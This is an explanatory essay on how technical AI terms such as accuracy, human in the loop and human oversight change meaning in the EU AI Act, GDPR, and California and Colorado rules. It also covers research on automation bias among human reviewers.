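# How technical AI safety terms change meaning when they become law

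## What does the law need from a technical term?

Laws on artificial intelligence take much of their vocabulary from the people who build and study AI systems. Engineers talked about keeping a "human in the loop" and about a system's "robustness" before legislators did, and researchers gave the name "hallucination" to model output that has no basis in fact or in its source. Legislators and agencies have since put these terms, or variants of them, into the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (the AI Act), a number of American state laws, and the voluntary documents of NIST, the US standards institute. When a term moves into law, it can come to refer to something else, or it can keep referring to the same thing while the work a company must do to satisfy it changes. Both are forms of drift, and how much either one matters depends on what a court or regulator has to do with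 the term.

Engineers use "accuracy" to mean the share of test cases with known answers that a system gets right. In data protection law, accuracy is a duty that applies to any organisation holding personal data. The organisation must take reasonable steps to make sure the data is not incorrect or misleading about any matter of fact, and must correct or delete what is wrong without undue delay. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses different terms for the two. The ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023) uses "accuracy" for the legal principle and "statistical accuracy" for the engineer's measure. This guidance is under review after a change in the law in 2025.

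A system's statistical accuracy doesn't determine whether an organisation meets the accuracy principle in data protection law. A system might be right about 99 job applicants in 100 and still leave a false statement about the last one on file, which the employer then has to correct. Another system might guess rather badly, and the organisation could still satisfy the accuracy principle by recording the outputs as statistically informed guesses instead of facts. But the ICO also considers statistical accuracy under a separate principle, fairness, which requires the system to be accurate enough for its purpose.

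An accuracy figure can mislead. If 90% of the mail reaching an inbox is spam, a filter that labels every message as spam is 90% accurate and lets no genuine message through. So engineers use finer measures, such as precision (the share of flagged messages that are spam) and recall (the share of spam that is flagged), and choose between them according to which mistake does more harm. Engineers want to know which measure was used and on which data, while a lawyer wants to know who owed the duty, to whom, and what evidence would prove a breach.

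### Kinds of text and their force

How far a definition binds anyone depends on the kind of document that contains it.

| Text | Who writes it | What follows from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute (in the EU, usually a regulation or directive) | The legislature | Fines, lawsuits or removal from the market, as the text provides |
| Agency rule (in the EU, a delegated or implementing act) | An agency or the European Commission, using power that the legislature granted | Much the same, unless a court finds that the agency went beyond its power |
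| Guidance | Usually the authority that enforces the law | Nothing directly; a court may read the law differently, but the company has to defend its own reading |
| Harmonised standard | The European standardisation organisations, at the Commission's request | Nothing directly; the company loses the presumption that it complies and must show compliance another way |
| Voluntary framework | A body such as NIST | Nothing, unless a statute, a contract or a court gives the framework weight |

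The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a measurement and standards body within the US Department of Commerce, and it has no power to fine AI companies. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, offers organisations a common vocabulary and a way to organise their work on risk.

The documents lower in the table tend to be more precise. A legislature will write that a system must be robust, and a standard or guidance will give the test procedure and the threshold, if there are any. A company's engineers may therefore work mostly from a document that isn't legally binding, while its lawyers read a statute that contains no numbers.

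### The AI Act and its timetable

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies directly in every member state. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, describes four levels of risk for AI systems. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The second, high risk, covers uses such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI safety components in products such as surgical robots. The other two levels are limited risk and minimal or no risk. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Most of the vocabulary borrowed from engineering is in Chapter III, on high-risk systems, where Articles 8 to 15 cover risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act divides the duties between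 the provider, who develops a system and places it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it.

Those high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council followed on 29 June. The regulation was signed on 8 July, the date in its title. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties would have applied.

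The Act's high-risk rules on human oversight and robustness do not apply yet, so no court has had occasion to say what those words require. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Lawmakers attributed the delay to the late arrival of standards and national authorities. Eight of the Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025. The ninth, added by the Omnibus, bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and applies from 2 December 2026.

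### Why a good legal definition makes a poor technical one

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions of the two terms. They found that most of the official definitions derive from a few OECD texts and keep their ambiguities. They also set out three requirements for a legal definition. It must be administrable, so that an official or judge without technical training can decide from the text alone whether something falls under it. It must be provable, meaning that each element should match something a person can observe or document. And it must be stable enough to remain usable as the technology changes after the law is passed. A technical definition, by contrast, mainly has to help specialists use a term in the same way.

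Sun and colleagues' own proposal shows how these demands conflict. For present-day systems, they define an AI model as trained parameters and their architecture. An official could apply this definition, because retraining the parameters changes the model, while rewriting the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model) changes only the system around it. That distinction can settle which company owes which duty. But the definition fits little besides neural networks, and Sun and colleagues accept that it will become outdated sooner than their broader one, which describes a model as the reasoning or knowledge core of a system. The broader definition will last longer, but expert witnesses could easily disagree about what counts as the "core".

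Proof is a separate difficulty. A precise claim about accuracy specifies a measure, a dataset and a date, and the ICO warns that performance can fall when the population changes, for example when this year's customers differ from last year's. An accuracy figure written into a statute would be wrong for most systems from the start and would soon be out of date for the others.

The newest prohibition in the AI Act combines testable and open-ended wording. Even if a system was not built to produce the banned images, a provider may not market it if its design makes them "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A tester can check reproducibility by sending the same requests again and counting the results, which gives an enforcer something to prove. There is no such check for "reasonable and adequate". The preamble lists possible measures,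 including refusal training and output filters, and ties adequacy to the state of the art, which will change without anyone amending the law, so the rule can still apply to the next generation of image models.

A legislature can also regulate a technology without using the technical term. *About this guidance*, from the ICO, points out that UK data protection law never mentions AI, so no duty under that law depends on what counts as AI. The AI Act does define an AI system, and a company whose system doesn't meet that definition is outside the Act.

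### How a term changes on the way

Legislators sometimes narrow or widen a term. The Omnibus narrowed "safety component", one of the terms used to decide whether a system is high-risk, by excluding AI that serves only convenience or efficiency and whose failure would endanger nobody. An engineer's "human in the loop" has to act before the system can complete an action, but the AI Act's broader term, "human oversight", also covers understanding, monitoring, overriding and stopping a system.

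A third change turns a required result into a required procedure, and it is easy to miss because the term stays the same. The AI Act of 2024 required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff. Since the Omnibus, they have to take measures "to support the development" of AI literacy, and under the new article nobody has to guarantee any specific level of it.

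Lawmakers sometimes replace the word itself. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act used "user" for the organisation that runs an AI system under its own authority, whereas software designers generally mean the person at the screen. The final Act uses "deployer" instead. *User accounts* (Koivisto, Koulu and Larsson, 2024) compares the legal concept of the user with research on human–computer interaction and finds that the two do not match. It describes such imports as transplants, even irritants, meaning terms that enter law without a settled legal meaning and make later interpretation hard to predict. It also notes that the citizen about whom a public authority makes a decision is neither provider nor deployer, and hardly appears in the new vocabulary.

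Finally, legislators may adopt a word and leave others to define it. They did this with "reasonable and adequate" and with the "appropriate" level of accuracy that high-risk systems must reach, for which the harmonised standards are late. Those who define the term then decide how much its meaning changes.

### How words work between professions

A difference in meaning is not always a fault. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the early decades of a zoology museum at Berkeley, whose director, Joseph Grinnell, depended on amateur collectors, hired hands, a wealthy patron and university administrators. These people wanted different things and never came to a common view of what they were doing. They could cooperate because they shared what Star and Griesemer call boundary objects, which are things or ideas "plastic enough to adapt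 to local needs" yet "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites". A species or a map of California could be a boundary object. Groups define such an object loosely when they share it and strictly when they use it in their own work.

Grinnell also wrote exact procedures for collecting and describing animals, so that a specimen from an amateur could count as scientific evidence. Star and Griesemer give these standard methods equal credit for the museum's success. Harmonised standards are meant to do the same job for the AI Act, but for now the Act has shared terms without detailed procedures for applying them.

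Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, describe counterfeit boundary objects, terms that two groups read in incompatible ways while each believes the other shares its reading. With a genuine boundary object, both groups know that their readings differ. The ICO's pair of labels for accuracy passes this test because it makes the difference visible. They suspect that terms drawn from psychology often fail it. Article 14 of the AI Act, for example, calls for human overseers to "properly understand" what a system can and cannot do, and they object that nobody understands billions of parameters in the way one understands a colleague's reasoning. They object to NIST's "trustworthy AI" on similar grounds, arguing that trustworthiness is a character trait and that the word encourages a single certification when continuous checking of outputs would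 be safer.

The paper describes its analysis as conceptual, so whether drafters and engineers really held these mistaken beliefs about each other remains open. Some of its examples are weaker than others. It lists the Act's phrase "continue to learn" among the terms borrowed from psychology, but engineers use the phrase literally for systems whose parameters keep changing after release. The distinction is still worth keeping, because a footnote or a second label can manage a difference in meaning if it is acknowledged, and otherwise the difference surfaces in litigation.

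Boundary objects also need people who keep working together. *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects* cites Star's 2010 reminder that they arise where members of different communities have to collaborate. Engineers may advise while a bill is in committee, but once it passes, the people who handle the term every day are mostly compliance staff and company lawyers. The sociologist Lauren Edelman spent much of her career studying how such people affect a law.

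Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity holds that the law takes part of its content from the organisations it is supposed to govern. *Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) traces this process in American civil rights law. The statutes banned discrimination in broad terms, and managers worked out what compliance meant in practice: a written policy, a grievance procedure and diversity training. Lawyers on both sides came to treat these as signs of fair treatment, and in time judges did too, often without asking whether the measures worked.

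*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges increasingly deferred to employers' compliance structures, even inferring from their mere presence that an employer had not discriminated. Judges deferred most readily when plaintiffs had little power and when the legal theory required a ruling on an attribute of the organisation that nobody could observe. The second condition should worry anyone who writes AI law, because a judge cannot see robustness by looking at a model and may instead defer to documents that claim it.

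*Let's Talk* (2019), a review essay that applies Edelman's argument to financial regulation, identifies three conditions that encourage this process: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and intermediaries who interpret the rules for others. Until the standards arrive, the AI Act's high-risk chapter meets at least the first two. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of AI governance inside companies, concludes that AI policy is already subject to legal endogeneity, citing legal scholar Ari Waldman's finding that technology companies shaped privacy law in this way. For the AI Act, this is still a forecast. Edelman's figures come from American courts and a different field of law, and a similar count for the AI Act would need court judgments that do not yet exist.

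### A test for survival

Change of meaning alone is therefore a poor measure of damage, since a term may have to change before a court can use it and may have no legal effect if it keeps its textbook definition. A more useful criterion is whether a system that fails the technical test would also fail the legal one, and whether that failure would have consequences. This depends on whether the legal text names the same property as the technical one, whether anyone can test for that property, and what happens to the company when its system lacks it.

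The same criteria can be applied to AI literacy, a property of staff rather than of a system. The term still means roughly what a teacher would take it to mean, which is knowing enough about AI to use it sensibly. It is also testable, since an employer or an inspector could set an exam. If every employee failed, a regulator could have argued under the 2024 wording that the company's measures had not been aimed at a sufficient level of literacy. Under the present wording, a company that ran a suitable course has complied whatever marks its employees get, so the term fails the third criterion.

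## What does the law mean by a human in the loop?

The "loop" is a control loop, in which a controller measures what a machine is doing, compares that with what it should be doing, corrects it and measures again. A pilot flying by hand performs some of these steps, so the pilot is in the loop and the aircraft cannot complete the cycle alone. Machine learning researchers also use the phrase for people who label training data or correct a model during training, but laws on automated decisions draw on the older sense.

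In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles, the MIT engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels of automation that describe the positions a person can hold relative to the machine.

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job, up to handing it to the computer to carry out |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options |
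| 3 | The computer also suggests one option, which the person need not follow |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not take it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in good time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did |
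| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and determines whether to tell the person |
| 10 | The computer also determines whether to do the job at all |

At levels 1 to 5, nothing happens until the person acts. At level 6, the action goes ahead unless the person steps in, and the person is "on the loop". From level 7 upwards, the person is out of the loop and at best learns afterwards what happened. These labels became common in arguments about autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) used them to distinguish weapons that fire only on a human command, weapons that a human can override, and weapons that fire without human input.

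An engineer can check whether a person is in the loop by withholding the approval and watching whether the action goes ahead. The test is easy to run and its result is clear, but it doesn't measure how much attention the person pays. A recruiter who approves 50 rejections without opening a file and a colleague who reads every page are both at level 5.

The levels also don't specify which part of a job the computer does. In 2000, Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens rated automation separately for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A lender can fully automate the analysis with a credit score and leave the choice to a loan officer. The EU's highest court has since had to decide whether "the decision" in such a case is the score or the loan officer's answer.

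Legislators have mostly chosen their own variants of the engineers' phrase. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has "human intervention", the AI Act has "human oversight", California's rules have "human involvement" and Colorado's statute has "meaningful human review". These are different requirements with different effects. Depending on the law, a person's involvement can free a company from regulation, or be something the maker of a system has to design for, or be what a rejected applicant can ask for afterwards. (Governments have also pledged to keep AI as a whole under human control, which is a separate matter from who decides on a loan.)

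### A way out of regulation

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. Regulators can fine an organisation that breaks these rules up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

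Read literally, the word "solely" would let a company escape Article 22 by having an employee click a button. Europe's data protection authorities rejected that reading in guidelines finalised in 2018. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot fabricate human involvement. The person involved needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023, when it found that the human checks Uber made before cutting off drivers it suspected of fraud were little more than symbolic.

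The Court of Justice of the European Union went further on 7 December 2023, in a case about the German credit information agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). SCHUFA calculates how likely a person is to meet payment obligations and supplies the score to lenders. One lender refused a loan to an applicant, identified as OQ, after a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA for information about the data it held. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts.

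The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. It interpreted "decision" broadly and relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. It was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. OQ could not then require SCHUFA to provide information under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender could not supply information it did not have.

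In SCHUFA, the Court located the decision at the scoring stage, where no human was present, so the loan officer's freedom to ignore the score made no difference. The judgment therefore doesn't settle how much a person must do to keep a decision from being solely automated. It makes the outcome's dependence on the score the important question, and an investigator can count how often the two agree. But if the score is accurate, that count may be nearly the same whether the loan officer checks every file properly or checks nothing.

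California puts its test in the definition of the technology it regulates. The state's rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) take effect on 1 January 2027 and apply only to businesses that its consumer privacy law already covers. They cover a system only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which happens when a business uses the output to make a significant decision without "human involvement". *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists the three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the power to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

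If a company's reviewers meet all three conditions, its system is not ADMT and these rules impose no duties on the company. If they fail to meet any one of them, the company has to notify people before using the system, explain on request how it processed their information, and offer them either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the opt-out or appeal requirement has exceptions, including one for a tool used solely to assess an applicant's ability to perform in a job, as long as it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

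This arrangement gives companies as much reason to produce paperwork about reviewers as to employ real ones. A company can document a reviewer's knowledge and authority once, with a training certificate and a job description. But the reviewer has to do the analysis again for every decision, and the definition sets no minimum time for it. A court could easily defer to the training certificate, as Edelman found American judges doing with employers' written procedures.

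### A duty to design for oversight

Under the AI Act, software that sorts job applications is high-risk whether or not a recruiter makes the final choice. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them in or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The article prescribes no tests, so the checks in the last column are suggestions.

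| Article 14(4) | What overseers must be able to do | How an inspector might check |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | Question the overseers, then introduce faults and count how many they notice |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | Look at training and on-screen warnings, which show little about the overseers' actual awareness |
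| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Show overseers sample outputs and ask what they mean |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Attempt an override |
| (e) | Intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state | Press the button |

Points (d) and (e) are close to ordinary engineering requirements. Point (b) concerns a state of mind, and a person can be aware of automation bias and still give in to it. Experiments on human overseers have examined this problem.

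Article 14 requires a provider to ensure that people are "enabled" to oversee its system, and the system can comply even if they never override anything. It can also comply with a person on the loop, who lets actions proceed and steps in when something looks wrong. An engineer would not say that such a system has a human in the loop, so a company that advertises compliance with Article 14 as proof of one is claiming more than the article requires.

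Article 14 does require a human in the loop, in the engineer's sense, for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Under paragraph 5, the deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Anyone could test this by having one of the two withhold confirmation. However, the rule doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception is large because police forces and border agencies are obvious users of the technology.

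Article 26 requires the deployer to assign overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If those logs record overrides, an authority could see how often the overseers disagreed with the system.

Once the high-risk rules apply, authorities will be able to fine providers and deployers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of these duties. It would be much harder to fine an employer whose trained and authorised overseer accepts the system's output every time than a provider whose system has no working override, because Article 26 describes the overseer's qualifications in more detail than the work they must do.

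### A remedy after the decision

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) lets a person ask for human review after a decision has gone against them, if an automated system materially influenced that decision. It covers decisions on matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. The law applies from 1 January 2027 and replaces the state's 2024 AI law, which never took effect.

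Under the statute's definition of "meaningful human review", the deployer designates a reviewer who has the authority to approve, modify or override the decision and who "does not default to the system output". The reviewer must be trained to conduct the review and must consider relevant, available primary evidence, which for a job applicant would presumably mean the application as well as the score. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of inputs and the principal factors that produced it, though nobody has to disclose source code, model weights or other trade secrets.

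That last element goes beyond anything in Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. In Colorado, a review is not meaningful if the reviewer gives in to that bias. Proving that a reviewer did so in a single case would be hard, since a reviewer who confirms a rejection may simply agree with it. Although the statute doesn't require it, an employer could test its reviewers over many cases by including some outputs it knows to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch.

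The right to review arises only after an adverse outcome and only if the person asks, and the company must offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The legislature did not define that phrase and told the state's Attorney General to adopt rules by 1 January 2027 clarifying the section.

The first full attempt at a definition was the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, an August 2026 draft. Its Rule 7.7 called, "whenever feasible", for an independent reviewer who had not made the original decision and was not a subordinate of the person who had. Upper management could not steer the reviewer, and the employer had to protect the reviewer from retaliation. Automated decision-making technology could not assist in the review. The company had 10 days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to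 complete the review. It also had to keep a record of the evidence available and the reasons for the result.

The draft listed seven factors for companies to weigh together when deciding whether a review was commercially reasonable, including the size of the harm, whether anyone could reverse it, the company's size and the cost of the review. A company claiming that a review was not commercially reasonable had to prove it with specific evidence. If the decision was a severe and irreversible denial of "a basic human need", the draft presumed that a review was reasonable. In one of the draft's examples, a landlord refused to renew a tenant's lease because the software had counted rental violations that an investigation had cleared the tenant of. Rerunning the same software would not help this tenant, so a person would have to look at the new evidence.

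The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, objected to most of this. In a letter to the Attorney General, *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (Crenshaw, 2026), the Chamber argued that the statute requires only a trained person with authority to override the decision. It said that small businesses would struggle to find an independent reviewer, and that a ban on ADMT would make reviews slow and extremely costly for companies with thousands of adverse decisions. It also asked the department to define "basic human need" and to say that employment is not automatically one.

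The Chamber was right that the statute doesn't mention independence or protection from retaliation. Whether the Attorney General may add them depends on how far a power to "clarify and implement" a section goes. But the Chamber's summary of the statute doesn't mention the primary evidence, the information about the system, or the rule against defaulting to the system's output. A ban on ADMT may also be narrower than the letter implies, because the Colorado General Assembly excluded from the definition of ADMT some tools used solely to summarise, organise or translate information. A reviewer could perhaps still use software to organise a long file.

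The Chamber also objected to a sentence in the draft that treated a full reversal as an indication that a review had been meaningful. It feared that companies would look suspect whenever a reviewer confirmed a decision. But in one of the draft's own examples, a shop refuses a customer a store credit card, and the reviewer finds that the software worked as intended and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold. The reviewer can then confirm the refusal without a substantive review of the underlying evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires reviewers to consider primary evidence, so the draft required less than the statute on this point.

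The department issued a revised draft on 6 October. In a second letter, Crenshaw (2026) acknowledged some improvements but still found the section on human review too prescriptive. The comment period closed with a public hearing on 26 October, as scheduled in the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Business groups from technology, banking and other industries pressed for changes there, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, while the privacy organisation EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

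The Attorney General adopted the rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), published in a recruiting newsletter on 3 December, reported the adoption but noted that the rules were not yet final. The adopted text keeps the 10-day and 45-day deadlines and still bars AI from assisting in the review, so the Chamber lost on that point.

A company that refuses a review faces little immediate risk. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and Staney notes that companies have 60 days to correct a violation. A court order has also suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI developer xAI.

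### Ten seconds for each applicant

Suppose a large employer receives 200 applications for a job, and its software scores and ranks them. A recruiter who knows how to read the scores and is free to depart from the ranking spends ten seconds on each applicant, enough to see the score and the applicant's current job title. After 33 minutes, the recruiter invites the 20 highest-ranked applicants to an interview and rejects the other 180. An engineer would say there is a human in the loop, because no rejection goes out until the recruiter approves it.

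Under the GDPR, the employer would have trouble showing that the recruiter had any real influence, because the recruiter had authority but looked at almost none of the relevant data and followed the ranking throughout. If an outside company calculates the scores, applicants could also cite SCHUFA and argue that the score was the decision. The rejections are therefore probably "solely" automated, so the employer needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. Under the authorities' guidelines, automated screening may be necessary when a popular employer receives tens of thousands of applications, but people can read 200 applications themselves.

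The AI Act leads to a different result. If the recruiter can see the system's limitations, interpret its scores and override them, the provider may well have complied with Article 14, however quickly the recruiter works. The employer has a weaker case, because "necessary support" in Article 26 could include enough time to do the job. The provider's instructions may matter more in practice. If they require recruiters to read each application before rejecting anyone, the employer has broken its duty to follow them.

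In California the recruiter meets the conditions on knowledge and authority, but a glance at a score and a job title probably doesn't amount to analysing the output and other relevant information. The software is therefore probably ADMT, which entitles applicants to notice and an explanation, though they may still have no opt-out or appeal because of the exception for hiring tools. If the regulator accepted the ten-second glance as human involvement, applicants would have none of these rights.

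Colorado's adopted rules come closest to covering this recruiter's case. They presume that a score materially influenced a hiring decision if the employer reviewed it before or during the process. Staney describes the evidence that can rebut the presumption, which includes an independent review of substantial information other than the score and "the time reasonably necessary" to carry it out. Ten seconds is unlikely to be enough. The employer must therefore send each of the 180 rejected applicants a disclosure within 30 days, and each may ask for a meaningful human review. If all of them did and each review took 15 minutes, a trained reviewer would need 45 hours to re-examine decisions that took the recruiter about half an hour. The employer would likely argue that this many reviews are not commercially reasonable.

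The results change if the recruiter works differently. The table adds one version in which the software sends the rejections by itself and another in which the recruiter spends ten minutes on each full application, or about 33 hours in all. The table assumes that the AI Act's high-risk rules already apply.

| Regime | No person acts | Ten seconds each | Ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated | Probably solely automated | Probably outside Article 22, unless the recruiter still draws strongly on the score |
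| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk; may comply if a trained person monitors the system and can intervene | High-risk; the provider may comply, but the employer's position is doubtful | High-risk; both may comply |
| California | ADMT | Probably ADMT | Not ADMT |
| Colorado | Covered | Almost certainly covered | Probably not covered, if the employer can prove what the recruiter did |

An engineer would treat a recruiter who spends ten seconds on a decision the same as one who spends ten minutes, since nothing happens until a person acts. The GDPR and the laws of California and Colorado probably treat the ten-second recruiter much as they treat software that acts alone. A system that fails the engineer's test also fails these legal tests, and the employer then needs a legal exception in Europe or takes on additional duties in the two American states. Removing the recruiter matters less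 under the AI Act, because the software is high-risk either way and the Act may require only that a trained manager watch the rejections go out and be able to stop them.

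## Do the human overseers that the law requires catch errors?

Legislators who require human review assume that a trained person with authority and enough time will notice when software is wrong. Psychologists were testing that assumption decades earlier. They found that automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's output, leads people to make errors of commission, in which they act on bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

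In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring. Those with it missed events it failed to point out. They also followed its wrong recommendations when instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why better machines can make this problem worse. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator to watch for faults and step in. But an operator who no longer does the work by hand gets out of practice, and handling a fault takes more skill than routine operation. Even a motivated person can't keep their attention on a mostly unchanging display for much more than half an hour. And if a company installed the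 computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has little basis for overruling it.

Doctors may get out of practice in the same way. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found these growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in workload or patient mix could explain part of the drop.

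### Experiments with professionals

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists, who could see the images themselves, misclassified more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

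Language models produce the same effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, while the others scored 84.9%. All the doctors could use AI advice, so the experiment shows how much worse they did with bad advice than with good advice, but not whether they would have done better alone. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o did, but by Bainbridge's reasoning, a doctor who rarely meets a mistake is less likely to be looking for one.

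The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, ran an experiment closer to the hiring and lending decisions that the AI Act covers (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. Their results measured how well each "applicant" performed as an employee and as a borrower. The researchers then trained AI systems to predict that performance. A "generic" version included gender and nationality among its inputs, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version used neither input.

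In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. A third had no AI, a third saw grades from the fair version of the system, and a third saw grades from the generic version. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

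Researchers warned the professionals which way the AI system might mislead them, but this did not prevent discrimination. Professionals without AI favoured women over otherwise similar men. That preference disappeared with the fair version of the system and became a preference for men with the generic version. The professionals followed the generic version as readily as the fair one, even though the warning gave them more than the general awareness of automation bias that Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for.

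Yet they didn't follow either version closely. When the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and say they did not observe automation bias. But advice that people often ignore can still change the overall result if its errors are all in the same direction.

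The task was artificial, since few employers hire based on only six facts about a candidate. The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and an employer would have to supply that guidance.

### Green's case against oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence suggests they can't. Green argues that this makes the policies worse than useless. The promise of a human check lets an agency adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm without having to defend it. When the algorithm then does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker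 who had the final say, even if the caseworker had no realistic chance of spotting the error.

Green would place the duty on institutions. Before an agency could use an algorithm, it would have to justify using one for that decision at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process and could reject it.

The evidence that overseers cannot catch errors is more mixed than his argument requires. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate, and for a time a technical fault produced wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They knew what the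 caller had said and could look up the family's records, which gave them their own grounds for doubting a score. HIIG, a German research institute for internet and society, similarly concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases.

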